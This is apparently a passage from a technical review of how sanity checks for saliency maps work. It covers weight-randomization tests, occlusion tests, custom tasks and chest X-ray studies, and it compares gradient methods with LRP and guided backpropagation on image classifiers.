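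Binder and colleagues ran this test on three convolutional networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, with the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They made a blurred copy of each image, picked the 30 regions with the highest average score, and replaced them one after another with the matching patches from the blurred copy (Binder et al., 2023, supplement). Blurring removes texture but keeps the colours, so the altered image looks less odd than one with random patches. The regions measured 15×15 pixels in the main experiment and 8×8 in another. Thirty regions cover at most 13% of a 224×224 image at the larger size and less than 4% at the smaller size.

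Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants lowered the softmax output substantially more than the plain gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients did. The gap between LRP and the gradient methods also appeared on 5,000 photographs from MSCOCO, whose pictures often show several objects.

The ranking reversed when Binder and colleagues randomized the same three networks in a cascade and compared the maps by SSIM. The maps from guided backpropagation and LRP stayed more similar to the originals than the gradient methods' maps did.

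The occlusion result for guided backpropagation agrees with the earlier patch-covering experiment by Gu and colleagues. But LRP with the z+ rule did slightly worse than the plain gradient in that experiment, so not every LRP rule has this advantage.

### Why noise gets a good score

SSIM compares a patch $A$ of one map with the same patch $B$ of the other:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{C_1 + 2\mu_A\mu_B}{\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2} .$$

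Here $\mu$ is a patch's mean, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero.

If the two patches have the same mean, the first factor is 1 and SSIM equals the second. Suppose both variances are 0.05 and $C_2$ is 0.0009, the usual value for maps with scores between 0 and 1. Two unrelated patches have a covariance of zero, so their SSIM is 0.0009/0.1009, or about 0.009. Two patches with a correlation of 0.5 have a covariance of 0.025, so their SSIM is 0.0509/0.1009, or about 0.50.

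Binder and colleagues prove the general statement. If the means are fixed and the covariance is not negative, the expected absolute SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, and it is then at most

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2} .$$

Independent random numbers have zero covariance, so they reach this optimum while containing no information about the network. The same holds for rank correlation, whose lowest value under the corresponding assumption is zero.

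It was already clear that pure noise would pass the test, but the theorem also shows that noise distorts comparisons between real methods. A method could draw the same edges whatever the weights, and add fresh noise to each map. If the noise has the same variance as the edges, two of its maps have a correlation of 0.5, so their SSIM is about 0.50. If the noise has nine times the variance of the edges, the SSIM falls to about 0.11. Ranking methods by SSIM would place this one among the more sensitive, although its edges never respond to the weights.

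Comparing maps by mean squared error does not solve the problem. Binder and colleagues tried this in their supplement, dividing each map by the square root of its average squared score. Adebayo and colleagues had divided by the largest absolute score, which varies more from map to map because it depends on a single pixel. With Binder and colleagues' scaling, the error equals $2(1-c)$, where $c$ is the cosine between the maps, so unrelated maps with a mean of zero have an error of 2.

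The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients had errors close to 2. Binder and colleagues call this conspicuous because strong noise would produce the same value. But a method can also reach it without noise. When the output weights in the two-pixel network changed, the gradient map went from (3, 0) to (0, 3). The cosine between these maps is 0 and the error is exactly 2, yet both maps are correct. An error near 2 is therefore not enough to distinguish a noisy method from one that responds fully to the weights.

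### How far gradients resemble noise

The evidence that gradients behave like noise comes from *The Shattered Gradients Problem* by Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017). They studied untrained networks that map one number to another, with 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

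The explanation is a matter of counting paths. The gradient at a unit is a sum over all paths from that unit to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every unit on it is active. Because the weights are independent and have mean zero, the products for different paths are uncorrelated. Only paths that are active for both inputs therefore add to the covariance of their gradients. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half of the units in a layer and that a quarter are active for both. Each layer then halves the share of active paths that the two inputs have in common, so after $L$ layers the correlation is

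$$\frac{1}{2^L} .$$

With ten layers, this is about 0.001.

Skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, weaken the effect. In a simple residual network without normalization, each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by 2 and the covariance by 3/2, so the correlation after $L$ layers is $(3/4)^L$, or 0.06 after ten layers. With batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where $\beta$ scales the part of each layer that has weights. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 0.1 when $\beta$ is 1.

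This only partly supports the argument about the randomization test. The analysis applies to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the problem to lessen during training. All three networks in the 2023 comparison have connections that bypass layers. The theorem also compares the gradients of one network at two inputs, while the randomization test compares two networks at the same input.

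The noise in a gradient map is also deterministic, unlike the output of a random number generator. Computing the plain gradient twice for the same network and image gives identical maps, so any change after randomization must come from the weights. Noise can make the size of this change misleading, but it cannot cause a false pass for a deterministic method.

The noise still makes the map less useful, because a derivative that changes completely when the image shifts slightly is a poor measure of what the region around that pixel contributes. Averaging can make this worse in the occlusion test. A region with large positive and negative scores may average near zero and rank low, even though the output depends on it. Noise can therefore help a method in one test and hurt it in the other, which would account for part of the reversal.

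### Features that the lower layers ignore

The reply also argues that faithful maps should partly persist because the test leaves part of the network intact. The network is $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ is the upper part that the test randomizes. If changing a pixel does not change $\phi(x)$, it does not change $f(x)$ either, whatever the weights in $g$. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization.

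Binder and colleagues illustrate this with VGG-16. They kept everything up to layer 12, randomized the rest with five different seeds, and computed LRP maps for photographs of a fish, a golf ball and a church. Both before and after randomization, the maps highlighted the outline of the fish, the angler's fingers and the flagstick on the golf course, and assigned little relevance to the surface of a lake and the grass.

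Such shared zeros raise the absolute rank correlation between two maps, as the black pixels in MNIST did, but not the signed one.

To check that the pattern comes from $\phi$, Binder and colleagues summed the activations at layer 12 and explained this sum directly. The lake and the grass again received little relevance. But this map also came from LRP, and if LRP ignored the upper layers, the two maps would agree even if $\phi$ did respond to the lake. They could have checked this independently by changing the lake in the photograph and measuring how much the activations changed.

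The argument applies equally to the plain gradient because, by the chain rule, the gradient of $f$ is zero at any pixel that does not affect $\phi$. Such pixels can explain why no faithful map changes everywhere, but they do not by themselves explain why LRP maps change less than gradient maps.

### Skip connections

Randomizing a layer in a residual network does not change the signal that bypasses it. Binder and colleagues randomized single convolutional layers at four depths of ResNet-34, one at a time, and compared all 1,000 logits before and after. The logits stayed significantly correlated, so part of the network's output had persisted.

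They then split the LRP map into the relevance that passes through the skip connection and the relevance that passes through the layer's weights. When they randomized a layer in the last block, the skip connection's part hardly changed. The weights' part changed strongly, but it was weaker, so the whole map stayed largely the same.

Their formal version approximates the network as a sum,

$$\hat f(x;\theta_R) = A(x;\theta_R) + B(x) ,$$

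in which only $A$ depends on the random weights $\theta_R$. If the map for a sum is the sum of the maps, the map for $B$ must remain. For example, let the skip connection contribute $3x_1$ to a logit and the layer with weights contribute $0.5x_2$. Randomization might turn the second term into $-0.5x_2$. The true gradient then changes from (3, 0.5) to (3, −0.5), and the cosine between the two is 0.95. In this case a method whose map changed completely would be wrong.

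The argument is sound for a single random layer, but in the cascade the final layer, which turns features into logits, is already random, so there is no reason to expect the old and new logits to stay correlated. Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in VGG-16, which has no skip connections.

### Strongly active units

The third argument is that in any ReLU network, units with large activations tend to make large contributions to the next layer, even when the weights between the layers are random.

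Let $X_L$ be a set of large activations and $X_S$ a set of small ones, with every member of $X_L$ at least $K$ times as large as any member of $X_S$. A unit in the next layer adds up the activations with random weights from a normal distribution with mean zero. The total contribution of each set is then also normal with mean zero, and its spread is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared activations. The ratio of two such totals follows a Cauchy distribution. If the large set contributes a positive amount, the probability that the small set contributes at least as much is no greater than

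$$P = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{K}{\gamma} , \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}} ,$$

where $|X_S|$ and $|X_L|$ are the numbers of units in the two sets.

| Ratio $K$ | Sets of equal size | Four times as many small units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 25% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

These probabilities double if the comparison ignores the sign of the contributions. They fall if it uses the average contribution per unit. With $K = 10$ and four times as many small units, the bound for averages is 1.6%.

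The bound is useful only if activations in real networks differ this much. In their supplement, Binder and colleagues compared the top 5, 10 or 15% of activations in each layer with the bottom 10 to 50%, using averages over 1,000 images. The resulting probabilities were low in all three networks. One reason is that at least 30% of the activations are zero in most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

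Binder and colleagues use a monotonicity property to connect units' contributions to attribution maps. If two units feed only into the same higher unit, the one with the larger positive contribution receives an absolute score at least as large as the other's. They prove this for the αβ rule, Gradient×Input and Shapley values, the game-theoretic scores behind SHAP. They conclude that regions with strongly active units will dominate a map even after randomization.

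The theorem covers one unit, and only a few example maps support extending it to a whole network. Gradient×Input also has the monotonicity property, yet its maps change more than LRP's. The difference between the families must therefore arise lower in the network, from whether positive and negative terms cancel on the way to the pixels.

Randomization also preserves only the size of large contributions, not their sign. A random weight is negative half the time, so a region that raised the logit before randomization may lower it afterwards, and a faithful signed map should show this reversal. The theorem therefore justifies some persistence in absolute maps and much less in signed ones. Binder and colleagues say that the problem is worse when the test uses absolute scores.

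They add that the total relevance also stays positive whenever the logit is positive, provided that the biases are zero or negative and receive no relevance. A positive total barely limits the individual scores. In the three-unit network with four layers, the Gradient×Input map for the first output is (−112, 49, 64), which sums to 1.

### What the test can still decide

Binder and colleagues accept the randomization test in part. They agree that changing the parameters should change the network's predictions and therefore its explanations. They think the similarity score can show whether randomization has any effect on a map, but cannot rank the methods. Their 2022 preprint objected only to ranking two methods that both pass.

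A yes-or-no test is still evidence against a method whose map stays the same when the upper layers are randomized. Strongly active units can explain a moderate similarity between the two maps, but not an SSIM near 1, because random weights should still change which active regions matter most and in which direction.

The class comparison from 2020 raises the same problem without any random weights. Different classes share the same active units, so their maps may well have something in common, but this does not explain why plain LRP could not separate the zebras from the elephants. Low noise allows two maps to be alike, but it does not explain why the evidence for both classes would lie in the same places.

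The reply also uses different LRP rules from the one that performed worst in 2020. For the VGG-16 maps, Binder and colleagues used LRP-γ in the convolutional layers, with γ falling from 1.0 to 0.01, and LRP-0 in the fully connected layers. For ResNet-34, they combined the αβ rule with LRP-ε. None of the configurations they describe in detail uses the z+ rule throughout the network.

In the occlusion experiments, they used an αβ rule that chooses β separately for each unit. Let $P$ be the sum of the positive contributions to the unit and $N$ the size of the sum of the negative ones. The rule sets

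$$\frac{\beta}{1+\beta} = \frac{N}{P} , \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta = \frac{N}{P-N} ,$$

and limits β to at most 3. (The supplement prints a formula that amounts to $P+N$ in the denominator, which does not solve the equation and would keep β too small for the limit ever to apply.)

With this β, the αβ rule gives every input the share $z/(P-N)$, the same share as under LRP-0. The adaptive rule therefore differs from LRP-0 only where the limit applies, at units whose negative contributions exceed three quarters of the positive ones. These are the units where LRP-0 is unstable. If the experiments used this version, then apart from the treatment of biases, the rule did better than Gradient×Input mainly because it limited the effect of near-cancellations. It would be much closer to a stabilized gradient method than to the z+ rule. If they used the printed formula, β stayed below 1/2 and the rule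 was closer to z+.

### Weaknesses of the occlusion test

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is an imperfect criterion. Replacing patches produces images unlike those the network was trained on, and a different kind of replacement would give different results. They defend the test because it uses the trained network that people will deploy. Randomization creates an implausible network, and they see no practical use case that it would represent.

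This objection doesn't address the purpose of the randomization test. Nobody needs to explain a random network, but comparing its map with the trained network's map shows whether the explanation of the trained network depends on what that network has learned.

Blurring may also favour methods that highlight edges. It removes most of the detail from a patch of fur or feathers but barely changes a patch of clear sky. If a method picks the most detailed regions, blurring them will change the image a lot, and probably the output too. Guided backpropagation produces maps that resemble an edge detector's output. The comparison includes no edge detector, so it does not show how well a map could do without using the network.

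Class-insensitive methods can also score well on ImageNet's mostly single-object photographs, as in the experiment by Gu and colleagues. The MSCOCO experiment used pictures with more objects but explained only the top predicted label, so it did not test whether a method can distinguish one object from another. Its networks also started from ImageNet weights, so it is not a fully independent replication.

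The test also does not suit every method equally. Blurring a region is a large change, while the plain gradient measures the effect of a very small one. As in the investment example, the gradient may score poorly only because it measures something else. This explanation is weaker for Gradient×Input and especially for Integrated Gradients, which are designed to divide the output itself among the input features.

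### Maps that align with the input

Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2025 that one mechanism produces both the good occlusion scores and the insensitivity to weights. They measure how closely a map follows the image using the cosine similarity between the two, which they call input alignment. Their theory covers guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z+ rule, all of which remove negative terms during the backward pass.

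The argument for guided backpropagation starts with an active unit $j$ that has no bias. The dot product of its weights with the activations below equals its own activation $a_j$. If $r_j$ is the backward signal at that unit, the gradient passed to the layer below has the dot product $\sum_j a_j r_j$ with that layer's activations. Guided backpropagation removes the negative $r_j$, which can only increase the sum because no $a_j$ is negative.

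In the two-pixel network, both hidden units have the value 3 and the backward signal is (2, −1). The sum is 3 for the gradient and 6 for guided backpropagation. The gradient map (3, 0) has a cosine of 0.71 with the image (1, 1), and the guided map (4, 2) has a cosine of 0.95.

Zheng and colleagues prove that such a map approaches a copy of the image in a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters. Nie and colleagues had shown this for guided backpropagation with Gaussian weights. The newer proof requires only that the filters be independent, have mean zero, and be equally likely to point in any direction. In a VGG-16 with random weights, a ring-shaped distribution, which also favors no direction, gave about as much alignment as a Gaussian one. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 gave much less.

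Another theorem explains why the alignment carries over from layer to layer. It assumes that the weight vectors of the units in a layer are orthogonal and equally long. Suppose two units have the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the input is (3, 1), so their activations are 3 and 1. A backward signal proportional to the activations produces the map (3, 1), whose cosine with the input is 1. A signal that is equal at both units produces (1, 1), whose cosine with the input is 0.89. So a signal that resembles a layer's activations tends to resemble that layer's input even more closely.

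To measure this, Zheng and colleagues started from the ordinary gradient of VGG-16 and replaced its backward rule layer by layer, beginning at the output. The map followed the image more closely as more layers used one of the altered rules. This alignment was stronger with random weights than with trained ones. Trained weight vectors are less orthogonal and vary more in length, so the theorem describes the random network better than the trained network, whose decisions people want to explain.

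By this account, randomizing the upper layers changes little because random weights align the signal about as well as trained ones do. The size of the activations matters less than Binder and colleagues suggest, since starting the backward pass from the most or the least active units in the higher layers made almost no difference. This is a good objection for guided backpropagation and the z+ rule, but it does not show that strongly active units are irrelevant to every LRP rule.

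Zheng and colleagues explain the occlusion scores in a similar way. A pixel gets a high score when it belongs to a pattern that many active units respond to, because hiding it disturbs those units and therefore the decision. They infer this from the theory rather than from an occlusion experiment, but part of it follows from the earlier findings. If the guided backpropagation map stays the same when the last layer is randomized, the maps from the trained and randomized networks will highlight the same regions, and hiding those regions will lower the trained network's output by the same amount. The high occlusion score of guided backpropagation therefore cannot come from anything the last layer has learned.

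## Custom tasks and deliberately broken models

Nearly all the results so far come from networks trained to name the one object in a picture. Sarpong and Commey allow for this by restricting the failure of guided backpropagation to "standard image classifiers" and calling it an experimental finding, not a theorem. The restriction matters because a map that outlines the only object in a picture looks right for a trained network and may also be right for a random one.

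Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected to the randomization test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They argued that if the trained and random networks give similar maps, the cause may be the task rather than the attribution method. They suspected that this happens with ImageNet, where the object that decides the label is usually alone and in the centre.

### Two objects, one label

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which only part of the image decides the label, so they knew which part a correct attribution map should highlight. In one task, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to an MNIST digit, or left the digit as it was. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, if any, both to 99% test accuracy, and compared their maps with those of a random network. With both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, the scores lay on the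 digit for the digit network and on the shape for the shape network, and the random network's maps looked different from both.

For photographs, they used TinyImageNet, a version of ImageNet reduced to 64×64 pixels. They split ten classes into two groups of five and paired a picture from the first group, such as an espresso, with one from the second, such as a baboon, in random positions. The label was always the class of the picture from the first group. They then fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 to an accuracy of about 77% (chance is 20%). Both methods highlighted only the espresso for this network, but they highlighted both pictures for a ResNet-18 with random weights and for the pretrained network before fine-tuning.

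In a third task, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the lower half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. Even for a whole digit, this network's guided backpropagation map clearly differed from that of a random network.

They judged all these maps by eye on a few examples, so the results show that both methods respond visibly to the change of network, but not whether they respond equally.

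### Is the task a confounder?

Yona and Greenfeld support the experiments with an argument from causal inference. They call the task a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. To correct for this, they average over tasks. With $E(x;M_t)$ for the map of image $x$ under a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ for the random network, the effect of training on the map is

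$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(x;M_t) - E(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t \mid X=x) .$$

If the ordinary digit task and the halved-digit task are equally likely, a whole digit is twice as likely to come from the ordinary task. The average therefore weights the ordinary task by 2/3 and the halved-digit task by 1/3. For guided backpropagation, Yona and Greenfeld took the difference on the ordinary task to be about zero, as the 2018 paper had reported. The difference on the halved-digit task is not zero, so the weighted average is not zero either.

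"Confounder" is not quite the right word for the task, however, because the randomization test compares two maps of the same image. In their own causal diagram, holding the image fixed already blocks the path from the task through the image to the map. The task still matters because each task has a different trained network, so the effect of randomizing it can differ too. That is a good reason not to generalize from ImageNet to all tasks, but it does not invalidate the ImageNet result.

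Averaging over tasks also makes the check easy to pass. Unless the differences happen to cancel, a method passes if its maps differ from the random network's on a single task, and almost any method that uses the network at all will meet that condition. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to distinguish between the existing methods, and that it gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation.

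### Retraining also changes the early layers

This conclusion goes too far, because training on the custom tasks can change every weight in the network, including the early-layer weights that guided backpropagation does depend on. In the two-pixel network, changing the output weights could not bring the cosine between two guided maps below 0.8, but retraining can. If the two hidden units learn the weights (2, 0) and (1, 0), so that neither depends on the second pixel, guided backpropagation assigns the whole score to the first pixel, as the gradient does.

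The same can happen with the espresso and the baboon. Fine-tuning favours dropping information about the baboon, and the network can drop it at any layer. If the early layers drop it, a method that ignores the later layers will still highlight the right picture. This is compatible with plain LRP's failure to separate zebras from elephants, because Gu and colleagues used a single network that recognised both animals, so training did not favour dropping either one in the early layers.

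Yona and Greenfeld compared the fine-tuned network only with complete networks. A more informative experiment would randomize only the fine-tuned network's upper layers.

They did not test LRP either, and its result can't be inferred from the one for guided backpropagation. A fully converged z+ map takes its pattern from the first few layers, so it would pass the espresso task if those layers had learned to ignore the baboon, and fail if the network chose between the pictures in later layers. LRP-0 should behave like Gradient×Input in either case.

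### Re-initialized weights as a software fault

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked whether an attribution map can help someone notice that a network is faulty. Three of the four authors had also worked on *Sanity Checks*. The team introduced four kinds of fault: a misleading background in the training images, wrong training labels, re-initialized weights, and test images unlike the training data. Re-initializing the weights repeats the randomization test, here described as a bug that wipes part of a network before someone uses it.

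For this fault they ran the cascade on a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and computed maps for 200 images with 17 methods. The gradient methods included the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients. The modified backpropagation methods included deconvolution, guided backpropagation, Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and several LRP rules. SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered inputs, completed the list. Besides SSIM and rank correlation with and without signs, they measured how large the change was relative to the original map $e$:

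$$\frac{\lVert e - e' \rVert}{\lVert e \rVert} .$$

The maps from guided backpropagation, deconvolution, Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and LRP-SPAF (a ready-made LRP configuration) hardly responded to the higher layers. LRP-ε and LRP-0 were among the better methods, and Adebayo and colleagues group them with Integrated Gradients as approximations of Gradient×Input. The methods therefore divide the same way as in Sixt and colleagues' work, with LRP-0 among the gradient methods.

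The claim is also narrower than the one from 2018, covering only the higher layers, where the earlier result still held after the bug was fixed. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) describes the same weakness in a newer variant called SplitLRP. Randomizing the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 made little difference to the relevance that reached the pixels.

### Weights learned from other data

Weights can be wrong for an image without being random. Adebayo and colleagues computed maps for Fashion MNIST pictures of clothes with a network trained on such pictures and with three networks trained on other data. Two of the three had the same architecture as the clothes network, but one had learned digits and the other photographs of birds and dogs. The third was the VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The table shows how similar the three networks' maps were to those of the clothes network, averaged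 over 190 pictures.

| Method | SSIM, digits | Rank correlation, digits | Rank correlation, birds and dogs | Rank correlation, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LRP-ε | 0.77 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
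| Deconvolution | 0.50 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| PatternNet | 0.58 | −0.14 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.77 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| LRP-SPAF | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Adebayo and colleagues describe the maps as visually similar but essentially uncorrelated in their rankings. This is true of the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP-ε, but not of guided backpropagation, whose maps had a correlation of 0.51 between the clothes and digit networks.

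The families do not separate cleanly, though. The rankings from deconvolution and PatternAttribution changed almost completely, although both methods hardly responded to changes in the higher layers of VGG-16, probably because the early layers differ here too. VarGrad kept some of its ranking, perhaps because its scores are variances and so have no signs to lose. SSIM does little to separate the families, since it gives the plain gradient 0.70 and deconvolution 0.50.

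### Faults in the training data

The families also performed alike when the fault lay in the training data. To create a misleading background, Adebayo and colleagues pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. They trained a small network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers on these pictures. When shown only backgrounds, the network predicted the matching animal for 97% of them, so it had learned to use the background.

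An ideal map would mark the background and leave the animal blank. The maps' SSIM similarity to this ideal was 0.62 for the plain gradient, 0.70 for Integrated Gradients, 0.58 for guided backpropagation and 0.65 for LRP-ε. Adebayo and colleagues also used a less strict target, the same mask weighted by the method's own map of the background without the animal. Every method scored at least 0.78 against this target, with 0.83 for the gradient and 0.82 for guided backpropagation.

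This is encouraging for anyone looking for such a fault, but it reveals little about sensitivity to weights. A method that always traces the bamboo, with or without the dog, would also match the softer target. The published scores include no network trained on normal backgrounds, so they can't show whether the emphasis disappears when the network stops relying on the background.

For the labelling fault, they flipped 10% of the labels in the bird and dog data, then compared a training image's map under a network trained on the wrong label with its map under a network trained on the right one. SSIM between the two maps was 0.73 to 0.99 across all methods, so none reliably exposed the wrong labels.

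This is less clearly evidence against the methods. A network that learned none of the wrong labels and got everything else right would reach 90% on the altered training labels. The actual network reached about 93%, so it may have learned as few as a third of the wrong labels. Where it still classified a bird as a bird, there was little reason to expect a faithful map to change.

### Whether people notice

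Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breed and an attribution map, and rated how ready the network was for sale on a scale from 1 to 5. The networks were versions of ResNet-50: a normal one, one with a re-initialized last layer, one trained on random labels, one trained on misleading backgrounds, and a normal one shown unfamiliar breeds.

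The participants firmly rejected the network with the random last layer because it named the wrong breeds. They rarely gave the attribution map as their reason, and the ratings did not differ significantly between attribution methods. The network trained on misleading backgrounds was harder to judge, because the test pictures had those backgrounds too. Its average rating with Integrated Gradients was 3.05, higher than the normal network's 2.81. With SmoothGrad it was 1.98, compared with 3.77 for the normal network.

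The study used only the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, partly because they had done well in the randomization tests. It cannot show whether the insensitivity of guided backpropagation or LRP to the weights would mislead anyone. It suggests that sensitivity to the weights has little practical value when the predictions are visibly wrong. The participants also knew what the breeds looked like, while users in another field might not know what a correct prediction looks like.

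### Chest X-rays

Medical images give a different ranking. In the short paper *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested an Inception v3 that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They ran the cascade on five methods and compared the maps by rank correlation and by their overlap with boxes drawn around the abnormality. Only GradCAM changed strongly. The other four methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad combined with Integrated Gradients, and XRAI, which collects Integrated Gradients scores into regions. When they retrained the network on randomly flipped labels, the gradient, the SmoothGrad combination and XRAI again changed little.

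This is direct evidence that gradient methods fail, but it does not favour modified backpropagation methods, because the paper includes none. The overlap score is also a poor test for a map that missed the pneumonia from the start, since its score has little room to fall. The rank correlation does not have this problem, although Arun and colleagues do not state whether they kept the signs.

In a larger study, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues added guided backpropagation and tested eight methods on two datasets, one for pneumonia and one for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. This time they compared signed maps by SSIM. They set each method's pass mark at the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network, each pair showing two different X-rays. A method passes if randomizing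 the whole network brings its SSIM below this mark, which means that changing the weights alters the map more than changing the X-ray does.

| Method | Pneumothorax: SSIM | Pass mark | Pneumonia: SSIM | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 | 0.314 | 0.253 | 0.315 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.306 | 0.239 | 0.230 | 0.212 |
| SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients | 0.567 | 0.501 | 0.324 | 0.600 |
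| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.723 | 0.646 |
| GradCAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.369 | 0.542 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.299 |
| Guided GradCAM | 0.409 | 0.627 | 0.494 | 0.564 |

Guided backpropagation passes on both datasets, the plain gradient passes on one, and Integrated Gradients passes on neither. Taken at face value, this reverses the 2018 result.

The reversal comes largely from the pass marks. On both datasets, randomization left the gradient maps less similar to the originals (0.250 and 0.173) than the guided maps (0.355 and 0.234). On pneumothorax, guided backpropagation passes by 0.004 and the gradient fails by 0.011, margins much smaller than the reported spreads of their scores (0.076 and 0.046). A method that produces similar maps for every patient also gets a more lenient pass mark. Guided GradCAM's mark, for example, is 0.627 on chest X-rays, where the ribs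 and lungs always lie in roughly the same place.

The cascading randomization result is more familiar, with guided backpropagation staying above its pass mark until the randomization reached the bottom layer. Arun and colleagues describe this as limited sensitivity to trained weights and cite the theory of Nie and colleagues to explain it.

They also measured how well the maps located the disease before and after randomization. On the pneumonia images, the plain gradient and GradCAM located it significantly better with the trained network than with the random one. Guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did not (p = 0.6 and p = 0.83), and SmoothGrad did better with the random network. On pneumothorax, training helped every method except SmoothGrad and its combination with Integrated Gradients. By this measure, gradient methods differ in whether they depend on the learned weights,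 since the plain gradient does in both datasets and SmoothGrad does in neither.

### Different routes, similar maps

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares both families on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. After full randomization, the αβ rule (α = 2, β = 1) kept more of its original ranking on the transformer than any other method, with a rank correlation of 0.454. On VGG-16, LRP-ε had a rank correlation of 0.341. The LRP-ε result is weak evidence against modified backpropagation, because LRP-ε with a small ε is close to Gradient×Input and the input factor may account for some of that correlation.

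The paper adds a way to look behind the map. It treats the backward pass as a random walk from the output to the pixels, with one set of rules that reproduces the gradient and another that reproduces the αβ rule. Each network then gives every possible path $\zeta$ a probability $\Pi(\zeta)$, and the Hellinger distance compares two networks path by path:

$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{\zeta} \sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}} .$$

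The distance between two networks is 0 if they use every path with the same probability and 1 if they share no paths. For both families, the distance from the trained network rose as soon as the top layer was randomized, then levelled off near its value for a fully random network. This distance was almost unrelated to how similar the maps of an image were.

The three-unit network shows how this is possible. With four layers and the z+ rule, walks from two different outputs start at different units, so they share no complete path and their distance is 1. But they reach the three pixels in nearly the same proportions, and the two maps have a cosine of 0.96. Under such a rule, the weights of the upper layers change the route that relevance takes, but the map shows only where it ends up. *Playing the Network Backward* therefore treats the insensitivity of the maps as a real failure, even where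 the calculation behind them has changed.

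## Revised tests and repeated measurements

In the original test, noise lowers the similarity between two maps, and randomising layers from the output down leaves the early layers trained until the end. Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to fix both problems, first in the workshop paper *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and then at greater length in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Two of the four researchers, Weber and Lapuschkin, had also co-written the 2023 reply that raised these objections. The group calls the original test the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT) and offers two variants. Smooth MPRT averages out noise before comparing maps, while Efficient MPRT compares only the maps' complexity.

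### Averaging out the noise

Smooth MPRT makes $N$ copies of the input and adds fresh Gaussian noise to each. It computes a map for every copy with the trained network $f$ and averages the maps. It then does the same with $\hat f_l$, a copy of the network whose weights are random up to layer $l$, and measures the similarity $\rho$ of the two averages:

$$q_l = \rho\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x+g_i;\,f),\;\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x+g_i;\,\hat f_l)\right).$$

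As in the original test, a low similarity counts in a method's favour.

Hedström and colleagues measured similarity with SSIM and ran the test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, ResNet-18 and seven attribution methods. Results changed little beyond 50 copies. With 50 copies, SSIM rose strongly for the gradient methods, so these methods looked less sensitive to the weights than before, while SSIM hardly changed for guided backpropagation and the z+ rule. The largest gap between methods during the cascade fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

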